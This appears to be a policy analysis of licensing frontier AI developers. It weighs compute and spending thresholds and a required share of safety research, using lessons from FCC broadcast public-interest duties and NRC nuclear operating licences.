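Epoch concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, but still outperformed it at tasks such as coding and search. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pre-training alone if it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch roughly estimates a tenfold saving in compute from limited data, and the figure varies from one test to another.

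This supports Hooker more than Heim and Koessler, though less decisively than it may seem, because Heim and Koessler had already accepted that post-training could be worth 5 to 20 times more compute and suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower as a buffer. Their recommendation to count only pre-training, because later stages usually added around 1%, has held up poorly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10–20% of a model's training compute. A statute that counted only pre-training would miss a growing share of that compute.

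GPT-5 also isn't evidence that compute has stopped mattering. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time and spare chips to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and it expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

Distillation is a more deliberate way to stay under a threshold. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" on text the teacher generates. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion active parameters generated 5 trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the teacher used another 5 × 10^24. If the law counts those operations, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the student is above the threshold.

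Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, counts the compute used to generate synthetic data as part of a model's training compute. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, from the US law firm Fenwick, adds that the EU can also classify a model as posing systemic risk based on its test results, so a low compute figure would not guarantee that the model avoids this classification.

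A company can also fine-tune a model that somebody else has published, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If the law counts only the compute that the company itself uses, the company may never come near a threshold.

A model often performs better when it has more compute for each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could let a model below the threshold perform as well as models above it. The gains have limits, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times more compute per question might be unable to use most of it well. Congress could count this compute toward the threshold, but whether a model was covered would then depend on how people use it, which a developer could not work out before training.

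These problems are serious for a law that reviews models one at a time, but less so for one that licenses companies, because a company that distils its own large model already crossed the threshold when it trained that model. Such a law would miss only companies that rely on other developers' large models and those that reach the frontier without a single training run above the threshold.

### How many models and developers are above the thresholds?

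Epoch's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations has 33 entries from 12 developers, including Aramco, the Saudi oil company. Epoch could not tell whether another 22 models belonged on the list.

Only two of the 33 models have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The list gives no figure for several leading models from OpenAI and Google. It puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, but Epoch's later article on GPT-5 uses a pre-training cost of around $200 million for GPT-4.5, which would buy nearly 3 × 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's price. Both estimates are rough and they fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's largest known model of the time needed a licence.

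The number of models above these thresholds will rise quickly if past trends continue. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts for the end of 2028 of 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25, with a range of 103 to 306 for the lower threshold. The forecasts assume that developers keep making their training runs larger, but GPT-5 shows that they sometimes do not. The supply of chips would allow larger runs, though. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

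The workload of a licensing office that reviewed each model would therefore multiply within a few years unless the threshold rose. An office that licensed companies would handle far fewer cases, since one developer often releases several large models.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 come from

Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26-operation threshold into US policy in October 2023, using it to decide which models companies had to report. Section 4.2(b) also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. The Secretary could therefore change the numbers without Congress, but a president could also drop the whole scheme without Congress, as President Trump did when he revoked the order in January 2025.

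The order gave no scientific reason for its numbers. Hooker notes that one biological model had exceeded the lower threshold, 10^23, by a factor of six without appearing clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Ball and Ramakrishnan found no research showing that models above the higher threshold, 10^26, are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of the higher threshold treated it as a rough way to describe the generation after GPT-4. Two years after the order, S. 2938 also used 10^26.

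Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. These duties do not amount to a licence, because the provider does not have to wait for permission.

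The Act leaves room to correct mistakes in both directions. A provider can argue under Article 52(2) that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, using criteria such as the quality of its data and its number of users. The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, which does not need full approval from the European Parliament (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025).

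An exemption of this kind makes more sense for safety tests than for a required share of safety research. A provider that proves its current model is harmless has a good argument against further tests of that model, but it hasn't shown that it can skip research on the models it will build next.

Even a regulator free to change the threshold would find it hard to know whether to raise or lower it. Better methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it, but cheaper chips also bring small companies above it, which is a reason to raise it. Hooker proposes a threshold that is reset automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk. But a developer planning a training run could not know whether it needed a licence if that depended on what competitors released later. Congress could solve this by basing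 the percentile on the previous year's models.

### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would choose developers by their spending. In their sample text, a "covered frontier developer" is one that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the number only as an illustration. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and it does not represent government policy.

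One argument against a compute threshold is that the law would have to answer too many questions about how to count compute. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and a statute would have to say whether the lost compute counts. If models keep learning after release, training never ends and the total grows without limit. A company might also use a covered model to invent a better design, then build a successor below the threshold. Companies would argue for whichever answers kept their models exempt, and regulators would have to audit training methods to check their claims.

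Many of the risks also come from the company as a whole rather than from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or run hundreds of small models together as one system. In his Senate testimony, Altman preferred a threshold based on dangerous capabilities, but a company could then delay regulation by not looking for those capabilities.

The argument is stronger still for a safety research share, because a threshold describes one model and the share would be a duty of the whole company. OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. But Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of projections, that OpenAI's annual spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, which a threshold for single models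 does not count. A law based only on the final run could have released OpenAI from a research duty in a year when its research was growing fast.

Revenue is another possible test, and accountants already audit it. But it would miss a laboratory that raised billions from investors and trained frontier models before it sold anything, and it would cover a large retailer with a modest AI team. Research spending is closer to the activity that Congress wants to license, but it is easier to disguise, because a company can call some of its researchers product engineers. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a test based on compute spending alone. Chip purchases and cloud bills are harder to relabel than salaries.

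They expect some companies to try splitting their spending among subsidiaries. US law has dealt with this tactic before. Banking regulators, for example, check whether companies are under common control. They count only five to ten US firms that develop frontier systems, so an attempt would be easy to notice.

Supporters of a spending test have a weaker answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend little. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months, according to Epoch's *Data Insights*. A spending test would miss a small company that adapted such a model for attacks. Leaving that company out would forgo little safety research, though, because a company that small has few resources for it.

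### A combined trigger

A statute could test both compute and spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest several combinations, including one that covers a company only if it has trained a model above 10^26 operations and also spends above a set amount. That version would exempt small companies, but it would also miss a large developer whose models all stayed below 10^26 operations.

If a licence carries a safety research share, it would be better to require one from any company that meets either a compute test or a spending test, and to apply the share only to companies above the spending figure. A company would need a licence before training a model above 10^26 operations, counting post-training and synthetic data. It would also need one if it and its affiliates spent more than $1 billion on AI research in the previous year or planned to in the current one. Planned spending is included because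 a new company has no previous year to examine.

Four invented companies show how this would work:

| Company | Largest model (operations) | AI research spending per year | Licence under a 10^26 test alone | Licence under the combined trigger | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer with one very large model | 3 × 10^26 | $9 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large developer with several efficient models | 6 × 10^25 | $9 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
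| Start-up with one large training run | 1.2 × 10^26 | $200 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company that fine-tunes published models | 10^24 | $50 million | No | No | No |

The second company is the main reason to add a spending test. The third would still have to show that its model was safe, but would not have to set up a research programme as large as those of its largest competitors.

A spending test creates a sudden jump in what a company owes. If the share were 10% of research spending and applied only to companies that spent more than $1 billion, a company that spent $990 million would owe nothing, while one that spent $1.01 billion would owe $101 million. Companies near the threshold would have good reason to hold spending down or classify it as something else. Congress could remove most of that incentive by applying the share only to spending above $1 billion, so that the second company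 would owe $1 million.

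## What did broadcast licences obtain from their public-interest duties?

Requiring a share of safety research would make companies do more of something that the market undersupplies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, has tried this with airtime. At various times it has expected stations to give a fixed share of their schedule to news, local affairs or children's education. These fixed shares let FCC staff handle routine renewals quickly. But stations chose which programmes to report as educational, and the FCC usually settled with stations that broke the rules and then renewed their licences.

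### Free airwaves in return for public service

Under the Radio Act of 1912, any citizen could get a radio licence by asking the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. By the 1920s stations were interfering with each other's signals, and Herbert Hoover, the Commerce Secretary, had no power to turn applicants away. In 1927 Congress created a commission to choose among applicants, and the Communications Act of 1934 gave the job to the FCC. Both Acts required stations to serve the "public interest, convenience and necessity", but neither defined the phrase.

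The public-interest duty was one half of a compromise, according to *The Public Interest Standard in Television Broadcasting*, a 1998 history by the Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Broadcasters. Educators, labour activists and religious groups wanted stations to be common carriers, which must sell airtime to anyone. Station owners wanted to choose what went on air. Congress let the owners choose, but in return it required them to act as trustees for everyone who could not have a station.

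The owners also got their frequencies free of charge. In a 2017 auction that illustrates what these are worth, wireless companies paid $19.8 billion for television spectrum, and just over $10 billion of that went to broadcasters who gave up their channels (FCC, 2026). Many present owners did pay for their licences, though, when they bought their stations from previous owners. *Broadcast radio and television*, a chapter of a 2011 FCC staff report, takes the view that such a purchase does not cancel the public duties.

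In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's Fairness Doctrine, which required stations to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views. A Pennsylvania station had refused to let the writer Fred Cook reply to a personal attack on him, and argued that the doctrine violated its freedom of speech. The Court reasoned that because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, the government could require licensees to share theirs, and that the audience's interests came before the station's.

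Critics of *Red Lion* argue that cable and the internet have ended the shortage of outlets, and that every valuable resource is scarce in an economic sense. Its defenders reply that more people still want a broadcast licence than can have one, so the government still chooses who may speak. The advisory committee adds that Congress caused some of the scarcity by ruling out common carriage.

The Fairness Doctrine may also have reduced the coverage it was meant to encourage, because a station could avoid complaints about balance by not covering a subject. Before abolishing the doctrine in 1987, the FCC collected accounts from journalists, including Dan Rather. He had worked at a Houston radio station owned by a newspaper, and recalled that the radio staff discussed how the FCC might react to a story, while the newspaper's reporters did not worry about the FCC.

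### How a station renews its licence

Section 309 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. § 309) sets out the renewal procedure. Subsection (k), which Congress added in 1996, contains the renewal test for broadcasters.

1. The station applies before its licence expires and certifies that it has kept the required records.
2. Opponents may file a petition to deny. They must support their factual claims with a sworn statement from somebody with personal knowledge, and the station may reply.
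3. The FCC decides whether there is a substantial and material question of fact. If there is none and the station passes the test in subsection (k), the FCC must renew the licence.
4. The test concerns the station's last term. The station must have served the public interest and committed no serious violations, and any lesser violations must not add up to a pattern of abuse.
5. If the station fails, the FCC may renew the licence with conditions or for a shorter term. To refuse renewal, it must offer a hearing and find that no mitigating factors justify a lighter sanction.
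6. Only after a refusal may the FCC consider other applicants for the channel.

Under the U.S. Code, a station's old licence stays in force until any dispute over its renewal is resolved, so a long case can benefit the station.

Until Congress ended the practice in 1996, a rival could apply for a station's channel and the FCC would compare the two applicants. This gave someone outside the agency a strong reason to look for failings in the station's record. But the FCC had to weigh the station's actual performance against promises the rival might never keep, and some rivals were suspected of applying only so that the station would pay them to withdraw.

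Reviews also became less frequent. Until 1981 every broadcast licence lasted three years. Congress then extended the term to five years for television and seven for radio, according to notes in the U.S. Code, and in 1996 to eight years for both. A television station that would once have faced eight reviews in 24 years now faces three.

The FCC often avoids deciding whether a station has failed the test. After an investigation that covered the children's programming reports of stations owned by NBC and Telemundo, the FCC renewed their licences under a consent decree, a negotiated settlement. Because the decree contained suitable conditions, the FCC did not have to rule on whether the violations were serious.

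### A tenth of the broadcast day

In 1973 the FCC adopted processing guidelines for non-entertainment programmes. Its staff could routinely renew a television station's licence if the station gave such programmes at least 10% of its airtime, or 1 hour 48 minutes of an 18-hour broadcast day. The threshold was 8% for AM radio and 6% for FM. Stations below their threshold faced fuller review.

A station could have filled that time with religious services or farming advice and still aired little news. In 1976 the FCC therefore added two 5% figures for commercial television within the 10%, one for local programmes and one for news and public affairs. Each came to 54 minutes of an 18-hour day.

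Because these guidelines were not legal minimums, a television station with 9% could still win renewal, but the commissioners had to consider its application themselves. The Benton Foundation's *Proposed Processing Guideline for Public Interest Obligations for Digital Television Broadcasters* (2005) later suggested a stricter system. Staff would approve renewals for stations that met its figures, the commissioners would consider those that missed them, and stations that consistently fell far short could have to apply for renewal early. A station with a small shortfall would then face some delay and legal fees, without its licence immediately being at risk.

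The evidence that the 1970s guidelines improved programming is mostly anecdotal. Lee Giles, a former news director in Indianapolis, told the FCC's 2011 staff that the duty to serve the public had shaped everything his newsroom did. Steve Schwaid, another news director, praised a separate rule that made stations consult residents about local problems, because it got journalists out of the newsroom. Both men believed in their work, and their recollections do not isolate the effect of the guidelines' percentages. Three-year licences and limited competition could also have encouraged stations to carry more news at the time.

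The FCC proposed loosening or ending the radio guidelines in its *Inquiry and Proposed Rulemaking; Deregulation of Radio* (1979). It repealed them in 1981 and the television guidelines in 1984, arguing that listeners and viewers would reward stations for carrying news. Mark Fowler, the FCC's chairman from 1981, called television "a toaster with pictures". The FCC still expected stations to cover community issues, but no longer specified how much.

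The FCC also tried to stop requiring radio stations to keep detailed logs of what they broadcast. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, largely upheld the radio changes but objected to this one. The court found it "almost beyond belief" that the FCC was relying on the public to report bad stations while removing the information that a complaint would need. The FCC eventually required each station to produce a quarterly list of the programmes it considered its most significant treatment of local issues.

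Some lists were of little use. Under "Community Involvement", one Midwestern station included a casting call for *America's Next Top Model* and a contest to win an ice cream cake. The FCC rarely saw the lists, since stations kept them in their own files and only had to certify at renewal that they existed. Stations now put them online, which helps, but in 2026 the FCC still reminded broadcasters that a one-word entry does not adequately describe an issue.

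An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it required a company to certify that it had met its safety research share but didn't require records of how each chip was used. The certificate would show only that the company had classified enough of its work as safety research.

### Three hours a week for children

In 1974 the FCC announced that television stations had a special obligation to children, but it did not say how much children's programming they had to air. In 1979 it concluded that self-regulation was not working, and in 1984 it repealed the policy. The advisory committee cites critics who say that children's programming then fell dramatically and that more of it promoted toys.

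Congress responded with the Children's Television Act of 1990, which limited advertising during children's programmes and required the FCC to consider, at licence renewal, whether a station had served children's educational needs. The Act did not set a minimum number of hours. Some stations claimed in their renewal papers that ordinary cartoons, such as *The Jetsons*, were educational.

In 1996 the FCC adopted a guideline of three hours a week and a tighter definition of the programmes that counted. They had to be designed for children, with education as a significant purpose. Stations that met the guideline qualified for routine approval on this point, and the rest went to the full Commission. For a station that broadcasts 18 hours a day, three hours is about 2.4% of weekly airtime, much less than the 10% guideline of the 1970s.

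The FCC loosened the guideline in 2019. Stations could now meet it with 156 hours over a year, the same amount on average, and could count some specials and short programmes. A station could therefore do less in one week and make up for it in another. This probably does little harm to children's television, but such flexibility would matter more for safety research, which may lose value when it comes late.

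An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2007) reports that scholars considered a fifth of the programmes billed as children's programming to have little or no educational value, and only a third to be highly educational. If those proportions held for a station's three hours, about an hour would be highly educational and 36 minutes would have little or no educational value. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't show how much good programming stations would have carried without the guideline, but it suggests that reported hours were a poor measure of what children learned.

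Comparing reported hours before and after 1996 would have the same weakness. A station could raise its total by making new educational programmes or by relabelling old entertainment, and no one could tell which from the total alone.

### Univision's telenovelas

Univision, the Spanish-language broadcaster, relabelled entertainment as educational on a large scale. From 2004 to early 2006, its stations counted telenovelas, or soap operas, towards the three hours of children's educational programming required each week. One of them, *Complices al Rescate*, followed 11-year-old twins who discovered they had been separated at birth and switched identities. Univision's lawyers argued that it taught children how "friendship, love and kindness" help people overcome adversity, according to The New York Sun's *Univision to Pay Record Fine*.

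This defence was hard to dismiss on the word "educational" alone, because almost any story teaches something. The 1996 definition was more useful to the stations' opponents. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2007) records their argument that the telenovelas were made for a general audience and did not have education as a significant purpose.

Outside groups opposed the renewal of Univision's licences. The United Church of Christ petitioned against renewal for its Cleveland station in August 2005, and the National Hispanic Media Coalition did the same for its San Francisco station in November 2006. They could build a case because anyone could watch the programmes and compare them with the reports Univision had filed.

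Univision was also being sold to private investors for about $13.7 billion, and it needed the FCC's consent to transfer its licences. The FCC could not give that consent while the complaints were pending, according to Next TV's *Univision Agrees To Pay $24M To Settle Kids TV Complaint*. In March 2007, nearly 19 months after the Cleveland petition, the FCC announced that it had approved the sale and agreed a $24 million consent decree with Univision, which also accepted two years of conditions. TV Technology's *FCC Approves Transfer Of Univision* reports that 24 Univision stations had aired the telenovelas.

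The complaints covered 116 weeks. If all 24 stations had missed all three required hours every week, they would have missed 8,352 hours of educational programmes, and the settlement would have cost Univision about $2,900 per missed hour. That may have been more than it saved by showing telenovelas instead. But Univision could not have been sure it would be caught, and the settlement was less than 0.2% of the company's sale price.

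Common Dreams doubts that the FCC would have acted as soon without the sale of Univision. If that doubt is right, the strongest pressure on Univision came from its urgent need to have the sale approved, and two routine licence renewals would have mattered much less. An AI company that needed permission for each large training run would need its regulator's approval more often than a broadcaster with an eight-year licence.

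Univision later paid another $300,000 to settle an investigation into advertising and web addresses shown during children's programmes. The FCC agreed to renew 41 of Univision's station licences as part of the settlement, according to TV Technology's *Univision Pays $300,000 to Settle FCC Investigation into Kidvid Violations*. The payment came to about $7,300 per licence.

### Four per cent of satellite channels

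Of the numerical duties placed on broadcasters, satellite television's is the closest to a required share of safety research. In 1992 Congress required satellite operators to reserve between 4% and 7% of their channel capacity for noncommercial educational or informational programmes. According to Current's *Set-aside of DBS capacity for noncommercial use upheld by appeals court*, this meant 7 to 12 channels for an operator with 175, the number DirecTV claimed in 1996.

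To meet this duty, an operator must make capacity available to national educational programming suppliers (FCC, 1998). Declaring some of its own channels educational is not enough. The operator must offer these suppliers reasonable prices and terms, as a later FCC order sets out, and the statute bars it from controlling what they show. The FCC still has to decide which suppliers are eligible, but it has less reason to argue about whether a particular soap opera is educational.

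The cable and media company Time Warner, not the satellite operators, challenged the duty in court. A district court struck it down in 1993 as a violation of free speech. In August 1996 the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Time Warner v. FCC*, whose text appears in Current's *Noncomm DBS set-aside upheld in Time Warner v. FCC decision, 1996* (1996). The panel applied the more lenient standard that *Red Lion* had set for broadcasting.

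The full court declined to rehear the case in 1997, but five judges dissented. In *Time Warner Entertainment Co Lp v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Stephen Williams wrote for them that satellite television had nothing like the scarcity that the Supreme Court had found in broadcasting in 1969, though he admitted he was uncertain about the right outcome. The original decision therefore supports a percentage set-aside on a platform that uses public spectrum, but its reasoning would be hard to extend to a business that does not.

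The FCC chose 4%, the lowest figure Congress allowed, according to Next TV. It took nearly six years to adopt the rules, partly because of the litigation. Congress should not assume that an AI regulator given a range of 5% to 25% for safety research would choose a number near the middle.

The percentage also exempts the smallest operators. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), part of the rule covers foreign-licensed satellite services only if 4% of their channels would come to at least one, which means they need about 25 channels before it applies. A spending test would similarly exempt small AI companies from a research share.

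Closed captions were easier to verify than educational value. Under rules the FCC adopted after a 1996 law, programme distributors had eight years to caption all new programmes that were not exempt. The rules exempted providers with annual revenue below $3 million and capped the amount any other provider had to spend on captions at 2% of its revenue. A viewer can see whether a programme has captions, so the FCC could require the captions and use spending only to limit the obligation. Safety research has no result as easy to check, which is the main reason to measure the resources that go into it.

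### When a station lost its licence

The FCC has rarely refused to renew a licence, and the advisory committee describes renewal after the deregulation of the 1980s as "virtually automatic". In the most famous case, the agency acted only because a court forced it to.

WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, aired a programme that urged racial segregation and refused to broadcast the views of civil rights activists. In 1964 the United Church of Christ and others asked the FCC not to renew WLBT's licence. The FCC held that members of the public had no right to take part in the proceeding and renewed the licence for a short term. In 1966 the D.C. Circuit ruled that viewers did have that right, which later allowed outside groups to challenge Univision. The FCC then held a hearing and renewed the licence again, but the court cancelled that renewal in 1969.

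WLBT's offence, using a public channel against much of its own audience for many years, was nothing like a small shortfall in programme hours. In its 2026 notice, the FCC cited two renewals it had sent to a hearing as evidence that it could act against stations that fail the public. One involved a radio station where a contestant had died after a dangerous competition, and the other a station that had gone off air for long periods. The notice also mentions an April 2026 order that made ABC's stations apply early for renewal, but it names no station that faced a hearing for airing too few educational programmes.

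The FCC has also been reluctant to judge the quality of news. Rocky Mountain Media Watch petitioned against four Denver television stations over violent content in their evening news, using its own analysis of several five-day samples from 1994 to 1997. The FCC dismissed the petitions because broadcasters are entitled to wide discretion over journalism, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *FCC recognizes 'widest latitude' for independence of news* (1998). The percentages of the 1970s had avoided such judgements by measuring only the amount of news, not its quality.

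In *Regulating Broadcast Programming*, Krattenmaker and Powe (1994) concluded that regulation of broadcast content "has failed miserably" and that broadcasters should have the same editorial freedom as newspapers. The advisory committee called the effort ambitious but "imperfectly realized". The record better supports a narrower criticism, that the FCC could count airtime but struggled to make stations use it well, and that its most severe sanction was too drastic for ordinary failures.

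### How a guideline can become a quota

The FCC also used numerical guidelines for hiring. A station faced closer review at renewal if its share of women and minority workers was less than half their share of the local workforce. In a city where minority workers made up 20% of the workforce, a station could avoid that review by keeping its own share at 10% or more.

The Lutheran Church-Missouri Synod owned two radio stations in Missouri and, for some jobs, preferred applicants who knew Lutheran doctrine. The FCC found its efforts to recruit minority applicants inadequate. In *Lutheran Church-Missouri Synod v. FCC* (1998), the D.C. Circuit rejected the FCC's argument that its rules concerned only recruitment and did not force stations to hire by race. The court reasoned that a station that depends on a government licence will try to meet the FCC's numerical guideline for minority employment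 to avoid an investigation. The guideline therefore pressured stations to hire by race, and the court held the rules unconstitutional.

The constitutional problem was race, so it would not arise with a percentage of compute, but the court's account of how licensees behave still applies. If an AI regulator routinely renewed the licences of companies that used at least 10% of their compute for safety research, and examined companies below that level, most companies would probably treat 10% as a requirement, even if the law called it a guideline. This could be an advantage, because the regulator would get most of the effect of a fixed rule and could still excuse a company with a good reason for reaching only 8%. But companies would have little reason to go above 10%, and a strong reason to label borderline work as safety research.

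The FCC also lost a case over a requirement that broadcasters file and publish a form on the race and gender of their employees. According to the Broadcast Law Blog, the court held that the FCC's power to act in the public interest must rest on specific duties that Congress has given it. An AI regulator with only a general mandate to license companies "in the public interest" might therefore lack the power to require a share of safety research.

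### What would carry over to AI

A processing guideline would be fairly easy to apply to AI. Staff could renew the licences of companies that met the required share of safety research and spend their time reviewing the others. The regulator would need better records than the FCC had, because viewers could see what Univision broadcast, but outsiders cannot see which experiments an AI company runs on its chips. Public complaints would catch few violations unless companies had to publish the research.

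A licence could reduce disputes over what counts as safety research by following the satellite rule. The AI Futures Project has suggested something very similar, that companies could donate compute to outside safety nonprofits. An outside group has no product to improve, so it has less reason than the company to pass off capability research as safety work. But while an educational broadcaster can use a television channel as soon as it is able to transmit, many safety experiments need access to the company's most advanced models as well as compute. A rule that transferred only compute would leave those experiments to the company.

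If a broadcaster loses its channel, the FCC can give the channel to another applicant who promises to serve the public better. The proposed AI licences are not limited in number, so refusing a company a licence would not free a place for a more responsible competitor. It would stop the refused company's new models and might also end the safety research that the licence was meant to secure.

The biggest difference between broadcasting and AI is that the government gave broadcasters exclusive use of a public resource, and could reasonably ask for some of their airtime in return. AI companies buy their chips or rent them from cloud providers, and one company's purchase does not make it illegal for another to buy more. A shortage of chips does not make AI companies trustees for the public, just as a shortage of newsprint does not make newspapers trustees. If the government gave a company free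 computing power, it could ask for a share of it to go to safety research in return. Requiring a share of the compute that companies pay for themselves needs a different justification, which is that their work with it could endanger other people. The government licenses nuclear power plants for the same reason.

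## What do nuclear operating licences require, and who pays for safety research?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear power plants, and its conditions are much more detailed than those for a television station. They range from the number of operators on each shift to the money for dismantling the plant. No US reactor licence appears to require its holder to spend a fixed share of its resources on safety research. Plant owners do pay for this research, but through fees to the NRC and through an industry institute that they join voluntarily.

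### Permission to build and permission to operate

Under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, a company needs a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence before it loads any fuel. It usually applies for the permit with a preliminary design, then submits the final design when it applies for the licence. Kovaleski reports in *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor* that the NRC approved construction of four gas-cooled reactors at the Long Mott plant in Texas after an 18-month review, but the owner still needs an operating licence.

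This system is weak because the company has spent most of its money before the final decision. In 1956 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, let a company start building the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit while safety questions were still open. Labour unions sued, arguing that officials would find it hard to refuse an operating licence to a finished plant. The Supreme Court upheld the construction permit in 1961, reasoning that the company had knowingly accepted the risk of building a reactor it might never run. Fermi 1 got its operating licence, and part of its core melted in 1966.

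Investors also face risk. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island spent more than $5 billion on it, then gave it up before commercial operation because the state and county refused to take part in evacuation planning.

In 1989 the NRC added Part 52, which allows a combined licence to build and operate a plant. The applicant agrees in advance to a list of inspections, tests and acceptance criteria, and the NRC confirms before fuel loading that the finished plant meets the criteria. Most arguments about the design therefore take place before construction starts.

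A nuclear construction permit resembles permission to train a model, and an operating licence resembles permission to deploy it. But a finished reactor can't melt down before it is fuelled, whereas staff can use a finished model, or hackers can steal it, on the day training ends. An AI law that copied the two steps would need to require the operating licence before the developer used the model internally.

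The combined licence would be harder to copy for AI, because developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, whereas engineers can specify in advance how much pressure a pipe must withstand. A research share is easier, because the company and the regulator can agree on the amount before training and check it before release.

### The conditions that bind an operator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to find that a plant will give the public "adequate protection", but does not define the phrase. The standard does not require zero risk, and the NRC generally presumes that a plant meets it by complying with NRC rules.

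Nuclear engineers can estimate how often accidents will happen. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a July letter from the NRC's independent expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, discusses draft thresholds based on such estimates. Designers would use traditional, conservative methods for accidents whose initial cause arises at least once in 10,000 reactor-years, which is about once a century for a fleet of 95 reactors. They could usually ignore causes rarer than once in a million reactor-years. An AI regulator has no comparable record for estimating frequencies, so it would find the "adequate protection" standard much harder to apply.

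Section 50.54 of the regulations sets standing conditions for every operating licence. For example, a plant with one running reactor must have at least two senior operators and two other operators on site during each shift. The owner must carry $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up the site after an accident, or as much as private insurers generally offer if that is less. The owner must also answer the NRC's written questions under oath.

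The staffing minimum is the licence condition most like a required share of safety research, because it sets an amount of work without measuring the result. Inspectors can enforce it by counting operators, each of whom the NRC has examined and licensed. A research share would be harder to enforce, because nobody licenses safety researchers and the same engineer may work on both safety and a product in one day.

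Each plant also has its own technical specifications, which set operating limits and the steps the operator must take if equipment fails. Typically, if a backup diesel generator breaks down and the operator can't restore it within 72 hours, the operator must start shutting the reactor down. The operator knows this in advance, and the NRC doesn't have to hold a hearing before the requirement applies.

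The NRC can also issue orders to plants that already have licences. It did this on a large scale after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve at Unit 2 stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of a misleading control-room light, the operators thought the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

Other plants had similar weaknesses, so the NRC imposed changes across the industry. Owners had to install instruments that showed directly whether relief valves were open, put a technical adviser on each shift, rewrite emergency procedures and set up centres for managing accidents. These orders were easier to justify than a requirement to do a share of safety research would be, because each corrected a fault that investigators had found.

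### The limit on new demands

Plant owners complained that demands after Three Mile Island came too fast for anybody to rank them by importance or cost. In 1985 the NRC tightened its backfit rule, which limits what it can ask of plants it has already licensed. A backfit is a change to a plant, or to the procedures or organisation needed to run it, that results from a new NRC rule or a new staff interpretation of an old one.

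Under the regulation in eCFR's *Backfitting*, the NRC must normally show that a backfit would substantially increase overall protection, and that this increase justifies the cost, before requiring it. The analysis covers factors such as the change in risk to the public and the cost of shutting down during the work. Radiation dose added up across everyone exposed is measured in person-rem, and in 2022 the NRC valued each person-rem avoided at about $5,200. A change that spared the public 1,000 person-rem would therefore justify spending about $5.2 million on that ground alone.

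The NRC must require any change it finds necessary for adequate protection, whether or not the change passes the two tests. It may consider cost when choosing among adequate methods, but not when deciding whether the plant has to reach an adequate level of protection. The NRC can also skip the tests when it enforces existing rules or redefines how much protection is adequate. It wrote the current rule in 1988, after the D.C. Circuit struck down the 1985 version for leaving room to weigh cost against adequate protection.

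NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment* describes draft requirements for plants to assess radiation doses from several sources at once, part of the rules that followed the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. The NRC dropped them because of the backfitting rule, after a commenter objected that it had not shown they were necessary for adequate protection and therefore had to provide a cost analysis.

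A similar rule for AI would make it hard to raise a company's safety research share once it had a licence. If a developer spent $9 billion a year on research, raising the share from 10% to 15% would cost it $450 million a year. The regulator would have to show that the extra spending would substantially increase safety, and nobody can yet say how much that much research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. The regulator could instead claim that adequate protection required the higher share, but a court might ask why 10% had been adequate the year before.

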